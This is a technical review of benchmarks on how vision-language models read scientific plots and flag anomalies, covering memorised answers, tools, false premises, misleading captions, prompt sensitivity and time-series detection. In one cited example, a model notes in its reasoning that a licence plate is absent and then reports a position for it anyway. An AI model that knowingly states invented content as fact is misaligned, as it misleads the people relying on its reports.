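A model can also give the right answer without reading the figure. Yoshitake and colleagues tried to prevent this by redrawing every figure and generally replacing the names of materials with symbols, so that a copper–silver diagram became one for metals "MA" and "MB". They still found that many correct answers came from memorised knowledge.

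In one of their problems, for example, the model must find the position of a peak in an X-ray diffraction pattern and calculate the spacing between layers of atoms. Any answer from 0.1934 to 0.2104 nanometres counts as correct, because the peak is hard to read exactly. The well-known spacing for iron, about 0.203 nanometres, falls inside this range. A model that guessed the metal was iron could therefore answer correctly without measuring the peak.

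Overall accuracy rose from 33% for GPT-4o in ChatGPT to 56% for the thinking version of GPT-5. But on 35 problems that most models had failed, the number of correct answers rose only from 7 to 10, compared with a rise from 38 to 66 on the other 102. The later model is clearly better at solving these problems, but the totals don't show how much of the gain came from reading the figures better and how much from knowing more.

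Answering from memory is the most worrying reading failure for a plot judge, because an anomaly is a departure from what the model remembers. A model that always reports the first peak of the cosmic microwave background's power spectrum at multipole 220, without looking, will misread every plot with a misplaced peak. If such plots are rare, its average reading score will barely drop, because 220 is the right answer for all the normal ones.

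One way to detect whether a model is answering without reading the plot is to repeat the questions without the image, since a question it still answers correctly is weak evidence that it can read the plot. A better check is to change the plotted data so that the right answer differs from the textbook one, and see whether the model's answer changes to match. Changing only the plot's appearance isn't enough. Yoshitake and colleagues found that changing colours, line thickness or fonts made no difference to the responses, but we would expect the same result from a careful reader and from a model that ignored the plot.

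### What cropping and code add

Tools let a model do more than look once at the whole image. With a cropping tool, it can select a region and inspect an enlarged copy, so the encoder uses all its tokens for that region. With code, it can find the pixel positions of two tick marks, select the pixels that match a curve's colour, and convert those pixels' positions into values using the formulas for linear and logarithmic axes.

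Anthropic ran three models on Chartography with and without a cropping tool and a workspace for running code. The tools made a very large difference.

| Model | Image only | With cropping and code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |

For Fable 5.1, the tools cut the share of wrong answers from 57% to 14%. They also mattered far more than the choice of model, since the weakest model with tools scored about twice as high as the strongest without them. Anyone who tests a judge through a plain chat request, with one image and no tools, may reject a model that would read the plots well in a better setup.

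Longer reasoning is not a good substitute for reading the plot correctly. Surge AI found that it often preserved a misreading of the chart instead of correcting it. Anthropic found that letting a model crop and analyse images can be much more cost-effective than longer reasoning alone.

Part of the benefit probably comes from recovering fine detail. In an earlier test, Anthropic had models locate buttons and other elements in screenshots, where the target typically covered less than 0.1% of the screen. With tools, the score of Claude Mythos Preview, which received images of at most 1,568 pixels on a side, rose from 79.3% to 93.0%. The score of Mythos 5, which received images of up to 2,576 pixels on a side, rose only from 87.3% to 90.7%. The models differ in other ways, but it makes sense that cropping helps most when the initial image has lost the most detail.

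Tools help less when fine detail is not the main difficulty. On GDP.pdf, a test of long professional documents, Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them.

Code can also return precise but wrong values, for example when the model mistakes a logarithmic axis for a linear one. Selecting a curve by colour can fail where two curves overlap or share a colour, and a tight crop can cut off the axis or legend. These problems are often easier to avoid when the judge is part of an automated analysis, because the script that made the plot can also produce an enlarged panel with its own axes.

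### From reading to flagging

A judge's precision in reading values limits how small an anomaly it can catch. Suppose its reading errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, and it flags any value that appears to be more than 10% away from the expected one. It will wrongly flag about 5% of correct values, and these false alarms add up if it checks many values on each plot. It will also catch a real shift of 10% only about half the time.

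If tools halve the reading error to 2.5%, the judge can lower its threshold to 5% without causing more false alarms, and it will catch nearly all 10% shifts. Raising the threshold instead would reduce false alarms. Better reading therefore helps with both missed shifts and false alarms, as long as the judge compares the values with the right expectation.

A judge with a mediocre reading score can still be useful for large anomalies. GPT-4o, which did poorly on unlabelled charts, solved seven of cmbagent's ten discovery tasks when it was the image judge. A curve that is several orders of magnitude too high is obvious even to a judge that can't read its height to within 5%.

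The greater concern is a model that reads plots very well and still misses anomalies. A question in a reading benchmark identifies what to look for. If the question is whether a spectral line has a dip at its centre, the model only has to check the centre. A plot judge has to notice the dip without being asked about it, then decide whether it is a problem. CharXiv, ChartMuseum and Chartography don't measure how often a model catches such anomalies unprompted, or how often it reports a dip that isn't there.

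## How prompts, captions and unreadable details lead models to invent content

Most reading tests ask about things the plot shows, so a model that always answers confidently can do well on them. To measure how often a model invents content, a tester has to ask about something the plot doesn't show or that nobody could read.

Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) did both in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* Their benchmark, SciFigBench, has 250 figures (99 bar charts, 99 line plots and 52 pie charts) from 187 preprints on machine learning and language processing. They tested eight models between March and May 2026. OpenAI and Google have since released successors to the two strongest, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

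GPT-5.2 and Gemini read ordinary figures about equally well. GPT-4o graded their descriptions, with people checking a sample, and GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 and Gemini 90.2. On 1,000 questions about the figures, GPT-5.2 scored 78% and Gemini 81%. Both did worst on questions about patterns, such as trends and anomalies, where GPT-5.2 scored 72% and Gemini 70%. Both also described line plots less well than bar or pie charts. A plot judge has to look for patterns, often in line plots, so these averages probably overstate how well the models would do as judges.

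### Unreadable labels

In 228 of the figures, Oamen and colleagues blurred text that a reader could not work out from the rest of the figure. They asked models about the text without hinting that anything had changed. When they blurred the label "Academic Funding" in one chart, GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appears nowhere in the chart, and didn't mention that the label was unreadable.

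GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of these cases and admitted uncertainty in only 8%. The figures overlap because a reply such as "the label is blurred, but it seems to be X" counts as both. Gemini admitted uncertainty in 71% of cases, and none of the other six models did so in more than 19%. The grader counted every specific answer as a fabrication, including correct guesses, which made up only 5% to 14% of the answers.

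Inferring unreadable text is sometimes reasonable. In another 215 figures, the blurred text could be inferred, like a missing number in a regular series of axis ticks. When the models gave a specific answer for these figures, Gemini was right 66% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 59% of the time. A judge that refused to infer anything would be less useful. The problem with GPT-5.2 is that it rarely warned when the text could not be recovered.

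GPT-5.2 acknowledged uncertainty about the blurred text in 23% of cases when describing the whole figure, but in only 8% when asked about the text directly. For Gemini, the rate rose from 59% in descriptions to 71% under direct questioning. Asking for a description first may therefore help with one model and not with another.

When an axis label is too small to read, a model like GPT-5.2 that is asked to check the units may invent a plausible unit and pass the plot, or invent a wrong one and flag it. Either way, its report will look like a normal reading. If a script made the plot, it can also give the judge the labels as text. Otherwise, the prompt should allow "unreadable" as an answer. The blur test didn't offer that option, and GPT-5.2 might have done much better if it had.

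### Questions with false premises

Oamen and colleagues also asked three misleading questions about every figure. Their examples come from a bar chart of factual errors made by question-answering systems:

- **Absent element:** The question mentions a benchmark line at 20 and asks how the results for one dataset compare with it. The chart has no such line.
- **Wrong value:** The question puts one system's errors at about 20, when the chart shows 14, and asks how they compare with another system's.
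- **Unanswerable question:** The question asks whether the differences between two systems are statistically significant, which the chart doesn't show.

A model scored 1 for rejecting the premise or stating that it couldn't answer, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for going along with the question. The table gives the average scores for this test and for a separate test of false captions.

| Model | Absent element | Wrong value | Unanswerable | False caption |
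|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

Every model did best on unanswerable questions, which ask for information the chart doesn't contain, such as p-values. Gemma 3 was the most extreme case, flagging nearly all of these questions but accepting most false premises. A model that correctly reports missing information can therefore still describe a line that isn't in the chart.

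In Oamen and colleagues' tests, absent elements were harder than wrong values for five of the eight models. GPT-5.2 and the largest Qwen model did slightly worse on wrong values, and Phi-4 scored the same on both. These scores don't quite support the paper's conclusion that absent elements were the most effective trap for all eight models.

The prompt for these tests included an instruction to say clearly if a question asked about something not in the figure. Without it, the models might have accepted more false premises and scored lower. The instruction may also partly explain why GPT-5.2 did fairly well on absent elements but very poorly on blurred labels, where it had no such instruction.

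### Why a presupposed feature is hard to reject

The question "How deep is the dip at the centre of the line?" presupposes that there is a dip. The model's task is to measure the dip, so if there is none, the model has to reject the task to give the right answer. The statement "There is a dip at the centre of the line" makes the same claim, but a model asked whether the statement is true has to decide whether the dip exists.

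A wrong value in a question is often easier to correct than a reference to an absent feature. The value belongs to a particular bar or curve, so the model can check it and use the right number instead. When the feature is absent, the model has no such replacement and has to search the plot and decide that nothing there counts as the feature.

Training may add to the problem. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) argues that models trained on questions whose subject is always in the image learn to accept whatever a question assumes. In its examples, such models invent details of absent objects, while a version of the same model trained to describe images rejects the question. These examples were selected, so they illustrate the explanation but don't show how often it applies.

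SciFigBench can't isolate the effect of presupposition, because its wrong-value questions also take the false value for granted. Two studies of photographs come closer by asking about the same absent object in different ways. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) asked whether a baseball scene without a cap contained one, and then what logo was on the batter's cap. Across one set of such photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly said the object was absent 87% of the time when asked directly, but when the question assumed the object was there, it rejected that premise only 59% of the time.

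*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, five of them with and without a reasoning mode, on questions about absent objects that resembled something in the photograph, such as a magazine where there was a newspaper. Average accuracy was 78% when models were asked whether the object was in the image, and 44% when the question assumed it was there, for example by asking whether the magazine was in the upper or lower half.

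In most of the errors that reasoning models made on questions that presupposed an absent object, the same model had correctly said that the object was absent when asked directly. So the model could often detect the absence but did not use that information in its answer. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked where a licence plate was. It stated in its reasoning that there was no licence plate, then continued, "But I have to answer the question." It answered that the plate was to the right of the street sign.

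Across the five models tested with and without reasoning, turning it on lowered average accuracy on the presupposing questions from 61% to 40%. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best model without reasoning, fell from 75% to 37%. A long explanation from a judge is therefore poor evidence that the feature it explains is real.

Models were also much less accurate when the absent object presupposed by the prompt looked like something in the photograph. Average accuracy was 44% for these lookalikes and 73% for absent objects that didn't resemble anything in the photograph. This is worrying for scientific plots because random noise nearly always contains something that looks a bit like a dip, a bump or a trend, so a prompt that asks about a dip could lead the model to report one.

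The same thing can happen between agents. In cmbagent's correction mode, if the judge invents a defect, the debugging agent starts from a false premise.

### False captions

A caption can mislead a model even when nobody asks a misleading question. Oamen and colleagues rewrote the captions of 100 figures, leaving about 70% of each caption true but adding two or three false claims, such as reversing the order of two methods or turning a rise into a fall. Models then described the figures with these captions in view. The score is the share of false claims addressed in the description on which it followed the image rather than the caption.

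GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored 0.89, so they followed the caption on about one false claim in nine. At that rate, a description that addresses three false claims has a 30% chance of repeating at least one, if the model's errors are independent. Phi-4 followed the caption almost every time.

False trends misled the models more often than false values did. Gemini followed the image on 95% of the false values but only 80% of the false trends. GPT-5.2 showed a similar difference, 94% against 84%, but it is less certain because the uncertainty ranges overlap. This may be because a model can check a value at one point but has to compare many points to check a trend.

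GPT-5.2's overall quality score barely changed, from 91.6 with the original captions to 91.3 with the false ones, partly because most of each false caption was still correct and useful. A judge can therefore write a description that scores highly but contains the error it was supposed to catch.

This matters most when the judge has to compare a figure with its caption or text, as in The AI Scientist. If the caption influences how the model interprets the figure, the model will miss a mismatch between the two. A rubric could have the same effect, because it describes what to look for in the figure.

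One remedy is to have the model describe the plot before it sees the caption or rubric, then compare its description with them in a separate step. Hiding the caption at first may do little harm, since GPT-5.2 scored 89.6 without captions. But some plots use symbols that only the caption explains, so the first step may still need a neutral list of definitions.

### Missing, irrelevant and contradictory information

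Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CHARTHAL*, a different team from the one behind PVFH-Bench, sorted the questions that lead models to fabricate into three types. Suppose a plot shows the temperature in Paris during 2020:

- An irrelevant question has nothing to do with the plot, such as one about share prices.
- A question about missing information fits the topic but asks for something the plot leaves out, such as the temperature in 2021.
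- A contradictory question starts from a claim that the plot disproves, such as a fall in temperature during a month when it rose.

The benchmark has 823 questions of these types and 239 normal ones, all about charts from CharXiv. Each type includes requests for simple facts, questions that need reasoning and open-ended questions. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers for some of the models.

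| Model | Normal | Irrelevant | Missing information | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 8 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 23 | 31 | 17 |
| o4-mini | 67 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 37 | 53 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51 | 65 | 70 | 19 |

GPT-5-mini did best on normal questions, but no more than 16% of its answers to any other type were acceptable. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was much better at recognising irrelevant questions and missing information, but answered only half of the normal questions acceptably. Someone who tested only normal questions would choose GPT-5-mini as a judge, even though it rarely points out when a question is bad.

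The failures in the table include invented numbers and, on open-ended questions, answers the grader judged too confident. GPT-5's overall score stayed at 34% with higher reasoning effort.

All these models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. GPT-5.2 does much better on SciFigBench than GPT-5 does on ChartHal, but this doesn't prove the newer model is better. The two benchmarks have different questions and grading rules, and ChartHal's prompts didn't tell the models they could decline to answer.

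Allowing a model to answer "unanswerable" can greatly improve its score on questions that have no answer. Wang and colleagues tested two small models on CharXiv's unanswerable questions, with and without an instruction that permitted this response. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score rose from 1.4 to 76, and the 7B version's rose from 18 to 57.

Wang and colleagues left the instruction out of ChartHal because they think it makes models too likely to decline to answer. They may be right. The 3B model scored lower than the 7B version without the instruction but higher with it, which is suspicious. But this comparison included only unanswerable questions, so a model that always answered "unanswerable" would have scored 100. Answerable questions would be needed to tell whether the models had become better at recognizing unanswerable ones or just more likely to decline.

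*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) argues that a test offering "unanswerable" as an option measures whether a model can recognise a bad question when prompted, not whether it will object on its own. This is a fair criticism of such tests as a guide to ordinary use, but it matters less for a plot judge, because whoever sets up the judge writes the prompt and can offer that option every time.

### Degraded images and invented trends

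A scanned or compressed plot creates a similar problem, since the model has to decide whether it can still read the image. Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Losing the Plot* with a dataset called CHART NOISe. They wrote a multiple-choice question for each of 100 charts, asking which of five statements was false. They then degraded the charts in ten ways, at a minor and a major level.

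| Version of the charts | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Strong Gaussian blur | 45 (16) | 54 (11) | 54 (11) |
| Strong motion blur | 49 (6) | 45 (25) | 77 |
| Strong change in contrast | 63 | 57 (1) | 57 (1) |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 59 | 68 | 67 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 61 | 75 | 85 |
| Key details covered | 60 | 65 | 76 |

The main numbers are correct answers out of 100. The numbers in brackets show how often the model complained about the image or asked for clarification. Most complaints were about blur. With the contrast changed, Gemini gave 31 fewer correct answers but complained only once. The models also often failed to mention covered details, although the covered area was at most 7% of the image.

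In the models' explanations for wrong answers, Shin and colleagues found invented values, mixed-up chart elements, unsupported reasoning and misread trends, such as a fall described as a rise. They report that these errors became more frequent as the images got worse, but they did not count them by type, so the study doesn't show how often a model invents a trend. All three models they tested have newer replacements.

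The test also has no control for false alarms. Every question contains one false statement and prompts the model to find it, so a model that would find fault with any chart description loses no points for doing so.

Shin and colleagues suggest screening images with an automatic quality score before giving them to the model. The score they tried fell as each type of damage got worse, but it didn't track the drop in accuracy very well. Gemini answered 79 questions correctly with strong pixelation, which got the lowest quality score of all, but only 57 with the contrast change, which got a much better score. A quality threshold would have to depend on the type of damage, and probably on the model as well.

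For a plot straight from a script, it is easier to avoid the damage by producing a clean, upright image. SciFigBench suggests that presentation matters even for recent models. Tilting the figures by 15 degrees cut GPT-5.2's description score from 91.6 to 70.2, and showing the whole page instead of the figure cut it to 77.8, though both lower scores come from a subset of 100 figures. Random noise had almost no effect.

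### Rephrasing and the order of options

A judge's verdict should not depend on harmless differences in wording. In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 open models on seven sets of multiple-choice questions about photographs. They varied the wording or the images and checked whether the answer changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise.

The consistency score corrects for chance. If s is the share of cases in which the model behaved consistently and r is the share expected from random answers, the score is (s − r) / (1 − r) when s is at least r. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and 0 means the model was no more consistent than random guessing.

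| Change | What the answer should do | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Question becomes an instruction | Stay the same | 0.78 |
| Shorter wording | Stay the same | 0.73 |
| Longer wording | Stay the same | 0.63 |
| "Not" added | Change | 0.35 |
| Opposite word, such as "shorter" for "longer" | Change | 0.09 |
| Two images swapped | Change | 0.46 |

With two possible answers, a score of 0.63 means the model gave the same answer about 82% of the time. So just making a question wordier changed nearly one answer in five. Some of these changes were from wrong to right, and average accuracy fell by less than that.

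When asked in separate questions which of two animals had longer fur and which had shorter fur, many models chose the same animal both times. A plot judge with this weakness might agree both that a plot is acceptable and that it is defective. Asking the two questions separately is an easy way to check for this, and contradictory answers are a good reason to send the plot to a person.

The order of the images also affects the answer. When Schmalfuss and colleagues swapped the left and right images, which also switched the correct side, the models still picked the same side in about 27% of cases. A judge that has to choose between two plots should therefore get them in both orders.

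Consistency varied widely among the models in PARC. InternVL2-40B averaged 0.71, while Qwen-VL averaged 0.14. Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones from the same family. These models are old and current ones are probably better, but someone using a current model would still need to check it.

### Prompt sensitivity on images of radio galaxies

*Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models* (Drozdova, Kinakh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on scientific images. The models had to sort 104 expert-labelled images of radio galaxies into FR-I galaxies, which are brightest near the centre, and FR-II galaxies, which have bright spots at their outer edges. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2-VL-7B, both since replaced.

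Gemini's error rate ranged from 13.5% to 33.7% across 12 text prompts that described the same two classes, with the image placed after the question. The best prompt told it to list the visible features, analyse them, estimate the probability of each class and only then decide. This is some evidence for asking a judge to describe the image before deciding, but across the models, prompts that asked for reasoning did worse on average and their results varied more.

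Giving the models labelled examples helped. When Drozdova and colleagues added the five most similar galaxies from the training data to the prompt, with their labels, Gemini's lowest error rate fell from about 14% to 9% and Qwen's fell from about 28% to 16%. But a majority vote of similar galaxies' labels, without any VLM, gave an error rate of about 21%. Qwen may have been partly copying the most common label. When the examples included both classes equally, which made copying useless, Qwen's error rate went back up to 27% and Gemini's rose to 11%.

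Small changes in layout also affected error rates. With similar galaxies as examples, Gemini's best prompt had an error rate of 9.6% when the image came after the question and 17.3% when it came before. Changing the order of the examples moved Qwen's error rate by up to 10 percentage points. Each image accounts for about one percentage point in a test of this size, so a lead of two or three points for one prompt may be due to chance.

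The most striking result was caused by the software that extracted the answers. Gemini's error rate was 81% with one prompt, compared with about 9% with the best prompt. The software took the last class mentioned as the answer, but Gemini often added an explanation that ended with a remark such as "it is definitely not FR-II", which the software recorded as FR-II. Guessing would have given an error rate of about 50%, so a rate of 81% was a sign that the scoring was faulty. A judge's verdict should go in a fixed field that software can read without interpreting the explanation.

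Drozdova and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Qwen's error rates were lower and more stable at lower temperatures. A low temperature therefore makes sense for a judge, but its readings can still be wrong and still depend on wording and order. Running a judge with several equivalent prompts will reveal more than running one prompt several times at temperature zero.

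### "Find the anomaly" and "Is there an anomaly?"

The evidence on presupposition suggests that a judge should be asked whether there is an anomaly, and not told to find one. But a bare yes-or-no question has its own cost. Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, put the same questions to models in open-ended, yes-or-no and multiple-choice form. On one set of photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B directed about 19% of its attention to the relevant part of the image for open-ended questions, but only about 12% for yes-or-no questions. ("Attention" here is a measure of how strongly parts of the input influence the output.)

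Fan and colleagues also took questions that models had answered correctly in open-ended form and asked them again in the other two forms. Three models each got more than 15% of these questions wrong in at least one of those forms. This probably overstates the harm, because some of the original answers were lucky, and the models would have gotten some of those questions wrong on a second attempt in any form. Still, together with the attention results, this finding is a reason to ask for a description before the verdict.

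Here are two prompts for the same plot, which shows a spectral line, a fitted Gaussian curve and a panel of residuals. The first presupposes an anomaly:

> This plot shows a spectral line with the best-fitting Gaussian curve and the residuals. Describe the anomaly in the residuals and explain its most likely cause.

The second permits "none":

> This plot shows a spectral line with a fitted Gaussian curve and the residuals. First describe the data, the curve and the residuals, and list anything you cannot read. If the fit is good, the residuals should scatter around zero without a clear pattern, and about 95% should lie within two standard errors. Then choose one verdict: "anomaly", "none" or "cannot tell". Many of these plots have no anomaly. If you choose "anomaly", give its position and approximate size.

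On a null plot, the first prompt is likely to produce many false alarms, because the model has to describe an anomaly and can usually find a candidate in the noise. The second prompt should produce fewer, because the model can answer "none". PVFH-Bench, which gives a rough idea of the difference, found that models wrongly accepted an absent lookalike 22% of the time when asked directly and 56% when the question presupposed it.

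If those were the false-alarm rates for plots, and a judge caught 90% of anomalies in a set where 2% of plots had one, about 3% of its flags would be real with the first prompt and 8% with the second. The true rates could be much lower, since PVFH-Bench uses objects chosen to cause confusion. Even so, better wording alone may not make a judge's flags trustworthy when anomalies are rare.

On a plot with a real anomaly, the first prompt will probably get a higher raw hit rate. Some of those hits will be for the wrong reason, because a model that must name something may pick a harmless wiggle and overlook the real dip. The second prompt may miss more faint anomalies, especially if the model readily declines to answer. But because it asks for a position and size, it is easier to check whether a flag refers to the real anomaly.

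If part of the residual panel is unreadable, the first prompt encourages the model to invent the missing details. The second gives it two chances to report the problem, in the description and in the verdict. Permission to do so had a large effect on the small Qwen models, which suggests that the second prompt will help. But if the judge answers "cannot tell" too often, people will still have to judge most of the plots.

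The sentence "Many of these plots have no anomaly" could also make the judge too lenient. It should be true of the collection, and testing the prompt with and without it, on both null plots and plots with planted anomalies, would show its effect. If the sentence lowers the hit rate as much as the false-alarm rate, the judge has become more reluctant to flag anything but no better at telling the two kinds of plot apart.

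## Flagging anomalies in time series and histograms

Most tests of whether VLMs can flag anomalies use time series, because a tester can plant an anomaly at a known position. The tester can also run conventional detectors, which work on the numbers, on the same series to check whether looking at a plot improves detection.

### Points, ranges and whole series

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three sizes of anomaly in *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?* Suppose a sensor records the temperature every hour:

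- **Point anomaly:** One value is far from what it should be, as in 20, 21, 35, 21. The expected value can depend on the context, so 5 °C may be normal for the year but odd on a July afternoon.
- **Range anomaly:** A run of consecutive values has the wrong shape, even if each value is normal. For example, the daily cycle goes flat for two days.
- **Whole-series anomaly:** One series behaves unlike the others recorded with it. Nineteen sensors trace a smooth daily wave, and the twentieth jumps between two levels.

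A point in a time series is anomalous if it differs from its expected value by more than a threshold. A range or a whole series is anomalous if its shape differs from the expected shape by more than a threshold. In histograms, the anomaly can likewise be a single bin, a group of neighbouring bins or a whole histogram in a set.

Xu and colleagues' benchmark, VisualTimeAnomaly, has 100 images for each type of anomaly. A single series has 400 points, and a range anomaly covers 20 of them. Each whole-series test shows 20 series, one of which is anomalous. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and other models from 2024 on the images three times. The best F1 scores, out of 100, were 4.09 for single points, 50.33 for ranges and 63.40 for whole series.

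They also tested conventional detectors. Isolation forest was the best of these at detecting single anomalous points. It splits the data at random and flags a value if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

| Method | Points: precision | Points: hit rate | Points: F1 | Ranges: precision | Ranges: hit rate | Ranges: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 44 | 98 | 62 | 12 | 65 | 20 |
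| Gemini, shown the plot | 11 | 2 | 3.5 | 23 | 61 | 33 |

The other four conventional detectors had F1 scores of only 7 to 18 on single points, but all four still beat Gemini. Gemini beat all five conventional detectors on ranges.

### Why a plot hides a single point

In a plot of 400 points that is 1,000 pixels wide, each point gets 2.5 pixels. A visual token 32 pixels wide, as in Qwen3.8, covers about 13 points, so one odd value changes only a small part of it. The model also has to estimate the odd point's position from axis labels that may be 50 points apart. Some of the low scores may therefore come from models that detected a spike but reported the wrong position.

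A 20-point anomaly spans 50 pixels and replaces a visible piece of the wave. If the model misplaces the anomaly's edges by a point or two, most of the answer is still right.

Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak numerical reasoning, and the image is only part of the problem. When GPT-4o received the values as text, its F1 on single-point anomalies rose only from 2.61 to 5.71. On larger anomalies, it did much worse with text than with the image, with F1 scores of about 12 and 30 respectively.

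Gaps in the data also have little effect on detection from plots. When Xu and colleagues deleted a quarter of the points, Gemini's F1 on one kind of range anomaly stayed at 30, while the conventional detectors' average F1 on single-point anomalies fell from 39 to 21. But the comparison puts the detectors at a disadvantage, because Xu and colleagues filled each gap with the series' mean, which can itself create a jump.

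### How newer models over-flag

Later models do better. *Structured Frequency-Domain Evidence for LLM-Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an F1 of 51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 33 for GPT-4o on plots from another benchmark, AnomLLM. But anomalies remain harder for models than most other features of a series. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 59% of anomaly questions correctly, compared with 71% of all questions.

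Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2026) published the underlying counts in *Tiny but Trusted*, so readers can see which kind of error is more common. They gave models 740 plots with 759 anomalies and asked for each one's start and end. One of the systems, VLM4TS, comes from *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025). VLM4TS gives GPT-4o a list of suspicious intervals from a simpler vision model and prompts it to remove false ones and add missing ones.

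| Method | Anomalies found (of 759) | False intervals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 242 | 837 | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 442 | 1,128 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 517 | 1,784 | 22% |
| VLM4TS with GPT-4o | 435 | 642 | 40% |
| Isolation forest | 362 | 378 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on this task | 576 | 223 | 72% |

The three general-purpose VLMs, all from 2025, returned at least 2.5 false intervals for every anomaly they found. This ratio makes them look more accurate than they were, because any interval that overlapped a real anomaly counted as a hit, even if it covered the whole plot.

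Isolation forest also had an advantage because the scoring limited it to flagging the most unusual 5% of points. It returned exactly 740 intervals, an average of one per plot, which was close to ideal for 740 plots with 759 anomalies. A VLM asked for its single best candidate might also have raised far fewer false flags. On a second benchmark, TSB-AD-U, the order reversed, with an F1 of 13 for isolation forest and 49 for Llama 4 Maverick.

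Much of the over-flagging seems to occur because the model hasn't learned what is normal for the data. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only to output the correct intervals, it found 516 anomalies, one fewer than before training, but its false intervals fell from 1,784 to 393. Adding written explanations to the training produced the further gains in the table. However, the training and test plots came from the same four collections, so a laboratory with different data shouldn't expect the same improvement.

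### Series with no anomaly

Zhou and colleagues chose series that contain anomalies, so their counts don't show how often a model flags a clean plot. Xie, Cohen and colleagues (2026) included clean series in *ARFBench*, a benchmark built from 63 software incidents at the monitoring company Datadog. Models had to say whether each of 111 series contained an anomaly. Always answering "yes" would score 84.7%, so 94 series had an anomaly and 17 did not.

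Xie and colleagues report each model's accuracy and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "anomaly" and "no anomaly". These two scores are enough to work out the counts.

| Model | Accuracy | Anomalies caught (of 94) | Clean series flagged (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "anomaly" | 84.7% | 94 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.3% | 94 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9% | 84 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 82.0% | 83 | 9 |
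| GPT-5.4 | 81.1% | 84 | 11 |
| GPT-5 without the plot | 82.9% | 90 | 15 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy of these models, but it flagged 107 of the 111 series. The other models caught nearly 90% of the anomalies when given the plot, and wrongly flagged more than half of the clean series.

With the plot, GPT-5 correctly passed eight clean series, compared with two when it saw only a written description. But it also missed seven more anomalies, so its accuracy was slightly lower. The improvement on clean series had little effect on accuracy because so few of the series were clean.

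Two experts in this kind of data answered a quarter of the benchmark's questions. On questions about whether an anomaly was present, they scored 89% accuracy and 76 macro-F1, while the models in the table scored 63 to 68 macro-F1 when given the plot. The experts were therefore better at telling series with anomalies from those without, although their sample was small.

If Gemini 3 Pro had the same error rates on a collection in which 2% of plots were anomalous, only about 3% of the plots it flagged would be anomalous. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because engineers had shared these series while investigating incidents, so even the clean ones may have looked suspicious. The measured false-alarm rate of 53% also comes from only 17 clean series, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 75%. All four models also have successors.

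Models over-flag only some kinds of plot. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* covers 36 electrocardiograms, which plot the heart's electrical activity over time. Doctors had confirmed by imaging that 24 of them came from patients with a blocked coronary artery. ChatGPT 5.2 caught 13 of the 24 and wrongly flagged only one of the other 12. Gemini 3 Pro caught 14 but wrongly flagged six. A neural network built for this task caught 23 and wrongly flagged four, while five emergency specialists, deciding by majority vote, caught 16 and wrongly flagged one.

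ChatGPT was as cautious as the specialists here and missed slightly more. One reason may be that the relevant change in shape is subtle. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, five recent models correctly classified the part of the trace that usually changes in a heart attack only 20% to 42% of the time, compared with 66% to 91% for the duration of the main spike.

### Filtering a detector's alarms

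A VLM's job is easier if a conventional detector has already found the suspicious places, because the plot can then show a short stretch in detail. Zhou and colleagues found that zooming in on the anomaly cut their trained model's false intervals from 223 to 150 and raised its hits from 576 to 630. But they already knew where to zoom, and in practice a detector would have to supply the position.

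Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Refining Time Series Anomaly Detectors using Large Language Models*. Their detector cuts a series into short windows and compares each one with windows from an earlier period known to be normal. It raises an alarm if the third most similar normal window is too different. The VLM then receives a plot of the suspicious window in blue over that normal window in green, and has to judge whether they have the same shape at the beginning, middle and end. In half of the settings, the prompt also describes the data, for example as a mixture of normal and premature heartbeats. Each model's verdict is the majority of its five answers.

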